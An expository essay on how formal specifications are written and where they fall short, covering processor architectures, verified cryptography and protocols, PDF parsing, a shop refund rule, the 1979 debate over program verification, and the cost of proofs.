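Arm spent five years making its manual precise enough for a machine. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, started with over 50,000 lines of pseudocode that nobody had been able to run. Removing syntax and type errors changed about 12% of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader. Gaps in the pseudocode were more serious. The processor's most basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English scattered through the manual. Reid then compared the specification with Arm's test suites, simulators and processors, and found bugs in all of them. Slides by ARM Research (2017) report that the testing used 11,000 programs and two billion instructions. Arm also used a model checker to compare five processors under development with the specification.

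RISC-V, a newer and much simpler architecture that anyone may use, has a formal model in a language called Sail. Armstrong and colleagues wrote it in about 5,000 lines, and it is complete enough to start Linux. The definition of a load instruction, for example, has these steps:

1. Add a constant from the instruction to the value in a register, to get an address.
2. If the address is misaligned, raise an exception.
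3. Translate the address into a physical one, and raise an exception if that fails.
4. Read 1, 2, 4 or 8 bytes from memory, depending on the instruction.

RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V architecture, has adopted the Sail model as an official reference, according to *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026). Sail can translate a model into definitions that people use in proof assistants to prove things about machine code. There was no established way to use Sail with hardware engineers' model checkers until *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) connected the two.

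### The order of memory operations

Reid's specification covers one processor core at a time. Specifying what a correct chip may do is harder when several cores share memory. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. If the four operations happened one after another, at least one core would read a 1. On most real processors, both can read 0, because each core may hold its write in a private buffer while it goes ahead with the read.

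Manufacturers allow reordering on purpose because it makes chips faster, so the specification has to state exactly which reorderings a program may observe. If it allows too few, it rules out fast designs, and if it allows too many, programmers have too little to rely on. Armstrong and colleagues describe these parts of the manuals as poorly specified, and cite research papers from 2010 to 2018 that worked on the rules. The rules for virtual memory and interrupts were still unsettled in 2019. Companies had already been selling multicore processors for years, so they did not need a formal specification to build them.

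### Spectre

Modern processors guess which way a program will branch and start running the likely instructions early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched can stay in the cache, a small fast memory. The Spectre attack, made public in 2018, makes the processor fetch data from an address that depends on a secret. The attacker can then work out the address, and so the secret, by timing its own memory accesses. McLellan notes that the problem had been in plain view in modern processors for 20 years.

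A chip vulnerable to Spectre can match its instruction set specification perfectly. Such specifications define what ends up in registers and memory but leave out timing and the contents of the cache, so no proof against them could have revealed Spectre. The seL4 confidentiality theorem has the same limitation. Once people knew to look for leaks like Spectre, Intel's existing tools turned out to be useful. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) adapted the symbolic simulation of execution clusters to search for data leaks, and found previously unknown potential ones.

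## What do proofs about cryptography specify?

People use "verified cryptography" for three different results: a proof that code computes the right function, a proof that a protocol keeps its secrets and authenticates the parties, and a proof that code leaks nothing through its timing. Each has its own specification, and software can meet one while failing the others.

### Multiplying modulo a prime

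Much of the cryptography behind secure websites is arithmetic modulo a large prime p, in which only the remainder after dividing by p matters. The specification of multiplication fits on one line:

mul(a, b) = (a × b) mod p

If p is 13, then 7 × 11 = 77 = 5 × 13 + 12, so the answer is 12.

Fast code avoids dividing, partly because the time a division takes usually depends on the numbers. Designers instead choose primes just below a power of two. For example, 13 is 16 − 3, so 16 leaves a remainder of 3, and the code can swap every 16 for a 3:

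- 77 = 4 × 16 + 13, which becomes 4 × 3 + 13 = 25.
- 25 = 1 × 16 + 9, which becomes 3 + 9 = 12.

This shortcut needs a final step that subtracts 13 from any result between 13 and 15 inclusive. Without it, the code stops at 14 for 2 × 7, because there is no 16 to swap, although the right answer is 1.

A widely used implementation of Curve25519, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, had a bug of this kind. According to *HACL* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017), Adam Langley reported in 2014 that his code skipped a necessary reduction. Curve25519's prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so only 19 of the numbers that fit in 255 bits are too large, and random tests would practically never produce one. Langley then tried to prove that his code met its one-line specification and so had no such bugs, but he gave up when he could not verify even addition with the tools of the time.

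The proof is hard because numbers this large do not fit in a processor's registers, so the code splits them into pieces called limbs. Poly1305, which computes a short tag to show that nobody has altered a message, works modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5. A typical implementation stores a number x in three limbs:

x = x₀ + 2⁴⁴x₁ + 2⁸⁸x₂

Each limb occupies a 64-bit word and has about 20 bits to spare, so the code can add two numbers limb by limb and carry later. A proof has to show that the limbs still represent the right number and that none of them overflows. Carrying mistakes were the leading cause of wrong results in the cryptographic core of OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses. In a talk, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues quoted an exchange about OpenSSL code whose comments wrongly said "doesn't overflow" and whose first fix was also wrong.

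Zinzindohoué and colleagues built HACL*, a library of verified C code that implements Poly1305, Curve25519 and several other algorithms. It has about 800 lines of specification for 7,200 lines of C, while seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification for 8,700 lines of C. They found it straightforward to write a specification from a published standard, and most of the work went into the proofs. The simpler ciphers and hash functions took about one person-week each, while algorithms that use large-number arithmetic took several person-months.

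Even a short specification can contain mistakes. Zinzindohoué and colleagues wrote a 70-line specification from the 25-page standard for SHA-256, which condenses a message of almost any length into 32 bytes. They ran the specification on the usual test inputs but noticed that these left out some lengths, such as 55 bytes, that might reveal an error in padding the message, so somebody still had to check the specification against the standard.

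### Verified code in browsers and phones

HACL*'s programmers choose the limbs and write the fast code themselves, while Fiat-Crypto, a tool from MIT, generates it. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, start with a general algorithm that works on lists of digits. They prove, for example, that

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

where "value" converts a list of digits into the number it represents. Once somebody has picked a prime and a word size, the tool turns the general algorithm into a long series of simple instructions. It then works out the largest value each variable can take and gives each one enough bits. One proof of the algorithm therefore covers every prime, and the team generated code for 80 of them.

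Google uses Fiat-Crypto's code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome and Android. According to slides titled *Fiat Cryptography*, the code probably runs in over 95% of browsers' HTTPS connections. Mozilla chose HACL*'s Curve25519 code for Firefox 57, where it performed 19,500 multiplications on the curve per second, compared with 15,100 for the old code. The Linux kernel and Python also use verified code from Project Everest, the collaboration that produced HACL*.

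Apple's *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer algorithms that should resist quantum computers. The library that contains them runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Apple's engineers translated the standards into Isabelle by hand and needed more than 50,000 proof steps to connect them to the code. They found that an early version of ML-DSA lacked a step and could, in rare cases, give wrong results, an error that Apple's existing tests would not have caught.

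Companies usually verify only parts of a library. BoringSSL, for instance, has a handwritten routine for the extended greatest common divisor. Fiat-Crypto includes a verified version of the same algorithm, but *GCD* (2026) points out that no proof connects the two. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries with a reputation for being verified. Nine were in code the proofs did not cover, including one that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal.

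### Two ways to model an attacker

A protocol is a sequence of messages, and it can give the key to the wrong person even if its arithmetic is flawless. A specification of a secure protocol has to include an attacker and define what that attacker can do.

In a symbolic model, messages are expressions. For example, senc(m, k) is the message m encrypted with the key k, and nobody without k can learn anything about m from it. The cryptography is therefore perfect by definition. The attacker controls the network, can read, drop, replay or inject any message, and can build new messages from parts of old ones. Tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif look for an attack, with no limit on the number of users or conversations.

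In a computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program that runs in a reasonable time and may make random choices. Cryptographers define security as a game. HMAC, for example, computes a tag from a message and a secret key. In the game, the attacker picks messages and receives either their real HMAC tags or the outputs of a random function, and has to guess which. HMAC is secure if, for every efficient attacker A, the difference

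| Pr[A guesses "real" when the tags are real] − Pr[A guesses "real" when they are random] |

is negligible, meaning that it is too small to be of any use.

*Modular Verification for Computer Security* (Appel, 2016) describes a proof of this for OpenSSL's HMAC code. Four researchers split the work. Two proved that the C code matches the official standards. A third proved that the standards agree with the mathematical description of HMAC that cryptographers had published in 1996, and the fourth proved that an attacker cannot win the game against that description. The last proof is the only one that uses probability, and neither of the last two deals with C.

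Computational models are closer to reality, but proofs about a whole protocol are easier to automate in symbolic ones. Some symbolic models miss real attacks because they simplify away what happens when an attacker sends a number that is not a valid point on the elliptic curve.

### Secrecy and authentication in Signal's handshake

Bob may be offline when Alice starts a conversation with him on Signal, so his phone uploads a set of public keys to Signal's server in advance. The PQXDH handshake uses these to give both of them the same secret key. It combines Diffie–Hellman, which a large quantum computer could break, with a newer method designed to resist quantum attacks.

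Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, state the handshake's security in a symbolic model. In slightly shortened form, the authentication property is

BobDone(Alice, k) @ i ⇒ (∃ j < i. AliceDone(Bob, k) @ j) ∨ X

The sign @ i means "at time i". If Bob completes a handshake apparently with Alice and gets the key k, then Alice has already completed a matching handshake with Bob and got the same key. This can fail only if, before time i, the attacker had stolen Alice's long-term identity key or one of Bob's medium-term keys (his "signed prekey"), or could break Diffie–Hellman.

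The secrecy property is

BobDone(Alice, k) @ i ∧ AttackerKnows(k) @ j ⇒ Y

The attacker can know Bob's key only if Y is true, which means that at least one of these things happened:

- Before time i, the attacker stole either person's identity key or Bob's signed prekey, or broke Diffie–Hellman.
- At any time, the attacker stole both of the single-use keys that Bob had supplied for this handshake, one of each type.
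- After time i, the attacker broke Diffie–Hellman, and at some point also stole Bob's quantum-resistant key.

Choosing the exceptions takes most of the judgement in writing these specifications. The last exception covers an attacker who records messages today and gets a quantum computer in twenty years. Breaking Diffie–Hellman will not be enough to read those messages. But X has no such protection, so an attacker who already has a quantum computer can impersonate Alice. Bhargavan and colleagues used both a symbolic and a computational tool in the first formal analysis of PQXDH, and their authentication result has the same limit.

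A handshake that nobody could complete would satisfy both properties vacuously, so Said and Morio also proved that every step of their model can happen.

### TLS 1.3

Formal analysis influenced TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures HTTPS connections, at an earlier stage. Project Everest began in 2016, while an internet standards body was still drafting the protocol. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reports that the researchers' work revealed several problems in the draft, which the body fixed before publishing the standard. The final document credits members of the project for attacks and fixes. Correcting a draft takes much less work than correcting every browser and server that has implemented it.

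Project Everest also planned to verify its own implementation of TLS, but only partly succeeded. The team verified the part that encrypts data once a connection exists. For the handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys, they wrote a detailed security proof on paper but never turned it into a machine-checked proof of their code. They blame several factors, including the changing priorities of a large team. Others have since proved the security of Bert13, a TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust.

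### Comparing the models with the apps

Proofs about Signal's protocol would mean little to its users if the app didn't follow that protocol. Said and Morio modified Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web to record their network messages and calls to cryptographic functions. A monitoring program then checked whether a formal model allowed each recorded event. They used Tamarin to prove the authentication and secrecy properties on a closely related version of that model.

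At first the monitor rejected correct behaviour. For example, Signal Desktop updates its keys once before encrypting the first message, but the model had left this step out. Said and Morio corrected the model whenever a rejected event turned out to be legitimate. They then tested both apps with random sequences of actions, such as sending several messages in a row or contacting a device that had lost its keys. The final models accepted every recorded run.

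WhatsApp publishes a description of its encryption but not its source code. Said and Morio built the first formal model of WhatsApp Web, working from its recorded behaviour. The whole WhatsApp study took three person-weeks. They found that WhatsApp sends read receipts outside its encryption scheme for messages. In Signal, receipts go through that scheme and can trigger a change of keys, so Signal may recover sooner than WhatsApp after somebody steals the current keys. Said and Morio found no attack that exploits this difference.

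They also introduced faults on purpose. The monitor caught a skipped signature check and a secret key sent in an extra message. It missed the same key inside the text of a chat message, because the model allows that text to be anything.

The study is good evidence that the models are accurate for the behaviour it tested, but weaker evidence that WhatsApp works as its designers intended. The models came from recordings of the app, so a mistake that appeared in every recording could have become part of them.

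Neither app guarantees that a conversation becomes secure again some time after an attacker steals a long-term key, though users would probably want this. Researchers already knew that such apps couldn't guarantee it, because the thief can use the key to start a separate session in the victim's name.

### Code that leaks nothing through timing

Correct code can still reveal a key by how long it takes to run. Suppose a multiplication routine returns immediately when one of its inputs is zero. It meets its specification, but anyone who can time it learns when a secret number is zero.

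HACL*'s specification for timing, called secret independence, compares two runs, like the seL4 confidentiality theorem. For any public input p and any two secrets s and s′,

trace(p, s) = trace(p, s′)

The trace lists which way the program goes at each branch and every memory address it uses. HACL* enforces this by giving secret numbers a type of their own. The programmer cannot use such a number to choose a branch or an array position, and cannot divide by it. To choose between a and b according to a secret, the code computes a mask m whose bits are all 1 or all 0, and then

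(m AND a) OR (NOT m AND b)

The processor performs the same steps either way.

As with crash freedom, nearly the same specification suits every program, but it doesn't cover every leak. An attacker may be able to measure a chip's power use, and on some processors multiplication takes longer for certain numbers. The HACL* work appeared shortly before Spectre became public, and its traces omit the memory accesses a processor makes after wrongly predicting which instructions come next. Apple proved only functional correctness for ML-KEM and ML-DSA and relied on testing and simulation to look for leaks.

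### Why the specifications were ready

Cryptographers had precise standards long before anyone wanted to verify code against them. Two programs from different companies can communicate only if they compute the same function, so a standard has to define every bit of the output. Security definitions also came early. The 1996 work on HMAC included a security proof on paper, 19 years before Appel and his colleagues checked one by machine.

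Programs often give a hash function its input in pieces, but the SHA-256 standard defines only the hash of a complete message, so Zinzindohoué and colleagues had to write their own specification for the piece-by-piece version.

The small size of the verified code also helped. HACL* covers a small set of modern algorithms, and its developers considered it infeasible to verify all of OpenSSL, which has hundreds of thousands of lines. Cryptography is therefore poor evidence that clear specifications are enough, because its successes came from code that was both well specified and small. Even with such code, Langley could not verify his addition in 2014.

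### The assumption that the algorithm is hard to break

A proof that code computes the right function does not show that the function is secure. Symbolic models assume perfect cryptography, and computational proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard. The HMAC proof, for example, assumes that the core of SHA-256 behaves like a random function. Appel notes that nobody knows how to prove this, although cryptographers generally accept it as close enough to the truth. In practice, confidence comes from years of failed attacks. Apple requires an algorithm to have survived sustained attacks by researchers around the world before adding it to its library.

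HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, did not withstand such attempts. The international team behind it included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). By July 2026, HAWK had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) then announced an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

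The attack makes it easier to recover a key by lattice reduction, a search for short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. The search works on one block of dimensions at a time, and the number of steps grows roughly exponentially with block size. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed, and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. Halving the block size reduces the number of steps to about its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴.

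The attack affected no production system. But if somebody had verified an implementation of HAWK as thoroughly as Apple verified ML-DSA, the proof would have remained valid after the attack. The code would still have computed exactly the signatures that HAWK's designers had defined, even though those signatures were much easier to forge than anyone had thought.

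## What makes a system easy or hard to specify?

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds lists five features that the most useful formal specifications often have. They are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, encapsulated, broadly agreed upon and stable under change. He thinks compilers, parsers and the other usual successes naturally have specifications like this, and that proving such systems correct is merely expensive. The verified systems described so far mostly support his view, but some lack one of the five features.

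### The five marks

A mathematically clean specification uses only a few simple notions. The specification for division on a chip is clean because it only requires rounding the exact quotient. Payroll systems often have no clean specification. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), a famous attack on program verification, mentions that the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. Each rate is simple arithmetic, but the specification must list them all because no short formula covers them.

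If a specification is easy to reason about, people can use it to predict what the system will do without studying the system itself. For example, a sorting function must return a rearrangement of its input in order, so people can immediately infer that the smallest number comes first. seL4's specification is harder to reason about, since it took separate theorems to establish whether one program could read another's data.

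An encapsulated system is easier to specify because it has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there. A compiler, for example, takes in the text of one program and outputs another. An online shop has no such clear boundary. Livshits (2026) points out in *The Specification Spectrum* that even a perfectly verified core has to interact with databases, caches and third-party libraries, which are much less predictable.

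Broad agreement means that designers and users both accept that the system should match the specification. Everyone who implements the SHA-256 hash function agrees on what it should compute. People have never agreed like this on what a file system should preserve after a crash. That did not prevent MIT researchers from choosing one answer and proving that their file system, FSCQ, satisfies it. But a program written for another file system may rely on different crash behavior.

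De Millo and colleagues saw the sharpest contrast between algorithms and real systems in the stability of their specifications. An algorithm's specification can last for centuries, while those of real systems "vary daily or hourly". Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers still has to meet the same requirement as in ancient Greece, whereas a shop's pricing rules change with every promotion.

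Dodds adds in a footnote that some systems are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop. For example, power failures in file systems became much easier to specify once researchers had the idea of a crash condition, although file systems themselves had not changed.

### Where ready-made specifications come from

When engineers set out to verify a system, most of the specification usually exists already, in one of six forms. The formulas below must hold for all values of their variables.

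| Source | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function | isqrt(n) = r, where r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ n < (r + 1)² | How long the program takes |
| Reference implementation | fast(x) = simple(x) | Whether the simple program is right |
| Inverse | decompress(compress(x)) = x | Whether the compressed file is any smaller |
| Published standard | leap(y) ⇔ (4 divides y and 100 does not) or 400 divides y | Whether the standard suits the purpose |
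| General property | Every access a[i] has 0 ≤ i < length(a) | Everything the program is for |
| Security property over all runs | view(x, s) = view(x, s′) | Whether the program does anything useful |

The function isqrt returns r, the square root of n rounded down to a whole number. Its specification is the formula r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². For n = 10, r is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The formula gives no method for finding r, so the programmer can choose a fast one.

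A reference implementation includes a method, usually a slow one. In a blog post on AI and formal verification, Keles describes how engineers can use one even when they cannot verify the fast program. They write a simple version in a proof assistant and prove that it has the properties they want. They then run both versions on the same random inputs and check that the results match. This lets them use the fast program instead of the proof assistant code, which is slow. Proof assistants usually define a whole number as zero with one added repeatedly, so even adding two large numbers takes a long time. But the fast program has only passed tests, so they can miss a difference that random inputs almost never trigger, like the one caused by the missing entries in the Pentium's table.

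The inverse specification, which requires only that decompress undo compress, is attractive because nobody has to describe the compressed format. But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it. The specification also doesn't constrain what decompress does with a damaged file or one from a different program.

The last two rows apply even to software that nobody could specify in full. Array accesses must stay in bounds in a game, a banking system or a browser. The security property could apply to an online accounting service, where x is everything that customer B may see, and s and s′ are two versions of customer A's private records. B's screen must look the same with either version. Specifying this property takes a little more knowledge of the program than specifying array bounds, because somebody has to decide what is private. For example, if A sends B an invoice, the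 invoice has to move from s to x.

### PDF in theory and in practice

The latest published standard for PDF, the Portable Document Format, runs to about 1,000 pages. An industry body, the PDF Association, maintains it, and a billion devices can open PDF files. But according to *Topological Differential Testing* (2020), complex formats such as PDF have de facto specifications that can differ substantially from the written ones. The sign of this is that programs differ in which files they accept as valid.

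SafeDocs, a DARPA programme, tried to deal with this. The PDF Association, in *DARPA's SafeDocs initiative*, lists three aims:

- Extract the syntax that files really use, including common violations of the standard.
- Find a simpler subset that keeps the essential features and lends itself to verified programming.
- Build tools for writing verified parsers for the subset, and for converting existing files to it.

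Galois won two SafeDocs contracts, worth $16.5 million in total, and spent several years trying to formalise PDF. It built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the job. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* explains that regular expressions and context-free grammars, the usual simple notations for file formats, cannot describe PDF. One difficulty is that a PDF file can contain a table of the positions of its parts, so a program has to jump around in the file instead of reading it from start to finish.

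The bigger difficulty in specifying PDF was commercial. When a file doesn't open, people tend to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that created the file. Every PDF reader therefore tries to repair broken files, and they all do it slightly differently. Suppose a file gives an image's length as 500 bytes, but the marker for the end of the image comes after 520. One reader might use the stated length and another the marker, so they could display the file differently. Because the file is invalid, the rules for valid files don't determine which reader is right.

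Dodds describes a large collection of PDFs in which some files are clearly good because they follow the standard closely, and others are clearly bad because somebody built them to exploit a security flaw. Most are neither, and the researchers could not tell whether to count them as valid.

Dodds himself says the finished specification described neither how real PDF readers behave nor how Galois thought they should behave. It probably could not have done both. A specification that accepted only files that follow the standard would reject a large share of the PDFs in use. One that accepted every file that some reader accepts would have to give a single meaning to files that different readers interpret differently.

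DARPA is more optimistic and credits the work with showing that the root cause of ambiguity can be eliminated. The PDF Association reports that SafeDocs researchers prompted several corrections to the standard, such as removing a rule that had mistakenly allowed curly braces as separators almost anywhere. The PDF Association's *SafeDocs latest research into securing PDF* (2021) describes another result, the Arlington PDF Model, which puts most of the standard into a form that programs can read. This work makes it clearer which files are valid, but it does not settle what to do with the rest. The PDF Association concedes that handling real-world files in the way customers expect is beyond any file format specification.

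Disagreements between parsers can also be dangerous. *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* (Menon and Woods, 2023) cites two widely used programs that read web traffic headers differently, which made it possible to extract private files.

Dodds lists parsers among the systems that are naturally easy to specify, but PDF is an awkward case. His classification works for formats where programs reject whatever the standard forbids, and vendors of PDF readers had a commercial reason to accept files that broke the standard.

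### Browsers, business software and user interfaces

Browser makers had the same problem with badly written web pages. They eventually added rules for repairing them to the HTML standard, which now defines how a browser should interpret any page, however garbled. So this kind of problem can be fixed, at least when a few companies make most of the software and are willing to agree.

A browser does more than read pages. Dodds suggests that its real top-level specification might be its user stories, short descriptions of what people want to do with it, and these are very hard to express formally. Chrome contains verified arithmetic with a one-line specification, but this brings us little closer to specifying Chrome as a whole.

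The individual rules of business software are often easy to write as mathematics but hard to discover. Dodds says that when he asks clients for the specification of a giant system, he gets two slides, or 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose, or both. If Galois then finds that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that six months ago. If he asks whether a certain behaviour should be allowed, they may never have thought about it. Dodds doesn't think the clients are careless, because engineers seldom need a view of the whole system, and an informal document can be wrong in places and still be useful to its readers.

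Some requirements for user interfaces and error messages are easy to specify, such as "pressing Cancel leaves the document as it was" or "every failed payment produces a message". De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that this kind of code makes up more than half of any real production system, and they went too far in calling it unverifiable by definition. But nobody can prove that customers will understand an error message, which is usually the reason for showing it.

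### Thirty days to return a coat

Consider a shop's rule that "returns within 30 days are refunded". A first formal version might be:

if returned − bought ≤ 30 days, then refund = price

Whoever writes the specification has to decide what each term means, starting with the dates. "Bought" could mean the day the customer ordered, the day the shop sent the goods or the day they arrived. "Returned" could mean the day the customer asked to send the goods back, the day she posted them or the day the warehouse received them.

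Suppose the shop counts from delivery until the customer registers the return online. Her parcel arrives in Los Angeles at noon on 1 June, and she registers the return at 6 p.m. on 1 July. By her calendar, 30 days have passed. In London, where the shop has its office, it is already 2 July, so 31 days have passed. By the clock, it has been 30 days and 6 hours. Under a 30-day limit, she gets her refund only if the shop counts dates in her time zone.

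Orders can also arrive in several parcels. If a coat arrives on 1 June and the shoes from the same order arrive on 10 June, the deadline for the coat is 1 July if each item's period starts when that item arrives, and 10 July if the period starts when the order is complete.

The price is harder. Suppose the shop takes £20 off any order of £100 or more. A customer buys a coat for £80 and shoes for £40, pays £100, and returns the shoes in good time. The shop could spread the discount over the items in proportion to their prices, so that the shoes carry a third of it:

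refund = 40 − 20 × (40 / 120) = £33.33

Or it could work out what she would have paid for the coat alone, which does not qualify for the discount, and refund the difference:

refund = 100 − 80 = £20

Both readings are reasonable. Spreading the discount treats it as part of each item's price, while recalculating stops customers from adding shoes to reach £100, then returning them and keeping the discount. A programmer could implement either one, write a matching specification and prove that the program meets it.

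A more general requirement narrows the choice a little:

total refunds ≤ total paid

This rules out refunding the full £40, because a customer who later returned the coat as well would get back £120 on an order that cost her £100. It allows the other two readings, but both have odd cases. With three £40 items and £20 off, spreading the discount gives a refund of £33.33 per item, so a customer who returns all three is a penny short. If a customer buys a £95 coat and a £10 scarf, pays £85 after the discount, and then returns the scarf, recalculating gives a refund of £85 − £95 = −£10. She would owe the shop £10, and somebody has to decide whether the shop wants that.

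None of this requires difficult mathematics. A shop assistant can settle such cases as they come up, but whoever writes a formal specification has to settle them all in advance or explicitly leave some open. Ordinary code also produces a result in each case, since the program has to pay out some amount, but perhaps nobody deliberately chose that amount.

### Four reasons why a specification is missing

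The refund rule is hard to specify mainly because nobody has decided what it means. This is very common, and Keles writes that most programs lack even an informal specification, so the implementation is the only specification they have. Verifying a program against itself is pointless, because f(x) = f(x) holds for every program. Somebody has to ask the people responsible what they want, which takes time, and they may reasonably answer that a case is too rare to bother with.

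Asking people what a system should do helps less when they disagree. The makers of PDF readers, for example, have made conflicting decisions about how to handle a broken file. The seL4 and CompCert teams had the same problem on a smaller scale, because their careful definitions of C did not match. A standards body can sometimes negotiate an agreement, as happened with HTML.

A requirement can also be settled today and change next month. The French railway's pay rates may have been clear to everyone there, but each time a rate changes, somebody has to update the specification and the program, and then repair the proof.

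Sometimes there is no mathematical vocabulary for what people want. Keles's example is speed on real hardware. Textbook analysis counts an algorithm's steps, but its running time also depends on caches and on how well the processor predicts the next instructions, and it varies between machines. This time is easier to measure than to specify. Such vocabulary can sometimes be developed. Keles notes that experts have built models for pointers, concurrency and randomness over the years, and the seL4 team bounded the kernel's response time on one particular board. De Millo and colleagues gave a harder example, SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. It works if it synthesises the chemical, and they could not see how anyone would begin to formalise that. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is a similar problem.

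### The argument of 1979

De Millo and colleagues mostly wrote about proof rather than specification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do this for thousands of tedious lines about a payroll program. They concluded that it was impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task. seL4 and CompCert have since refuted that, using software to check proofs that would be too tedious for people to read.

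Their points about specification have held up better. People's requirements for a program start out informal, but the program is formal, so at some stage somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof can cover that step. They also argued that a proof is worth something only if the specification and the program are independent, whereas engineers keep revising each in light of the other. Intel's Core i7 proofs later missed a bug because the design and the specification had inherited the same mistake.

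They also observed that the specification of a real system is often about as big as the system. seL4 comes much closer to this than HACL* does. Livshits expects that the specification of a messy real-world application will often be longer than the application, though he gives no measurements. The blog Computational Complexity (2021), looking back at the debate, says that for most theorems it is clear what you want to prove, but for a program it is difficult even to state this carefully.

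The journal printed a batch of replies in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (November 1979). The most detailed came from W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification. He accepted that no proof can validate a specification, and added that mistakes in specifications are usually more common than bugs in programs. He expected verified programs to go wrong like employees who "work to rule" and follow every instruction slavishly. A program might, for example, send somebody a cheque for $0.00 because no instruction ruled it out. He still thought the proof was necessary, since a program can be wrong even when everyone knows what it should do. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, adds that a better programming language is unlikely to settle whether a specification suits its purpose, because that usually depends on the world outside the computer.

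Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, agreed with the attack for practical reasons. In his experience, bugs were easy to fix once found, while a mistaken specification often meant rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing existing software. Enhancements requested by users took 40% of that time (about 19% of all staff hours), while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% (about 8%). These figures only partly support Hill. They are better evidence that requirements change, because users may ask for a new feature even if the original specification was fine.

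Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, objected that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the one it describes and just as likely to contain bugs. De Millo and colleagues took up this point in their response, asking why anyone would write the program if the specification was more reliable and could be run. When the specification is a reference implementation, the usual reason is that the program runs faster. Many specifications cannot be run at all, such as the formula for isqrt, which defines the right answer without giving a way to compute it.

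### Can the specification come first?

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued against the idea that engineers should complete the specification before starting the program. They argued that the available technology can force a change to the specification. If a programmer stores a stack in a fixed-size array, for instance, the stack acquires a maximum depth that nobody asked for. They also argued that building a system suggests improvements. A programmer who adds an existing search routine to a text editor may discover that it supports wild cards and decide that the editor should offer them too.

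The seL4 team ran into the first problem when its C proof forced it to add implementation limits to the specification.

Other researchers accepted much of this without giving up on specification. Berry and Wing (1984) compared writing a specification first with building a prototype first. Both methods had produced good software, and they suggested that perhaps this was because the implementation is, either way, the second time somebody thinks carefully about the problem. Parnas and Clements, in *A rational design process* (1986), conceded that nobody will ever derive a real product systematically from a precise statement of requirements, but they recommended producing the documents as if the product had been developed that way. Likewise, the seL4 theorem is about the specification the team had after many revisions.

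## Was specification the main obstacle, or were cost and demand?

The view that specification is the real limit on verification rests on a short argument:

1. Verified systems cluster in a few fields, mainly compilers, kernels, chip arithmetic and cryptography.
2. Systems in those fields are unusually easy to specify.
3. So people verified those systems because they were easy to specify, and left other software alone because it was not.

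Verified systems do cluster in particular areas, but the claim that those areas were easy to specify needs qualifying. FSCQ's developers had to extend their specification language before they could describe a crash, and researchers were still working out memory-ordering rules years after multicore chips went on sale. The weakest part of the argument is that ease of specification caused the clustering. People may have picked the same systems because the proofs were just about affordable, or because somebody badly wanted them.

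### Difficult or merely expensive

In Galois' essay, Dodds imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it hands over a formally verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. He thinks humanity would manage, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. He calls the task "merely expensive" and bets that it would cost less than $2.2 billion. He considers a verified web browser difficult, because nobody would know what to prove.

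This distinction undermines the third step of the argument. GCC could have much the same specification as CompCert, yet nobody has verified it, and Dodds says the same of almost every compiler and microkernel in use. He accepts that the effort of proof has been the main obstacle so far. His claim about specification is mostly a forecast of what will happen once proofs take little effort.

The known costs support him. Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team, in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude blog, 2016), puts seL4 at just under $400 per line of code, excluding one-off investments in tools and libraries. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) that this is about five times the cost of good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. Wayne cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code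 in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Shankar, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, estimates very roughly that a team could manage 1,500 to 3,000 lines per person-year.

Cheaper methods also provide most of the benefit. Wayne describes Cleanroom, a practice based on careful documentation and code review that can bring software below one bug per thousand lines without proofs or delivery delays. He concludes that full code verification is a waste of money for most of the industry.

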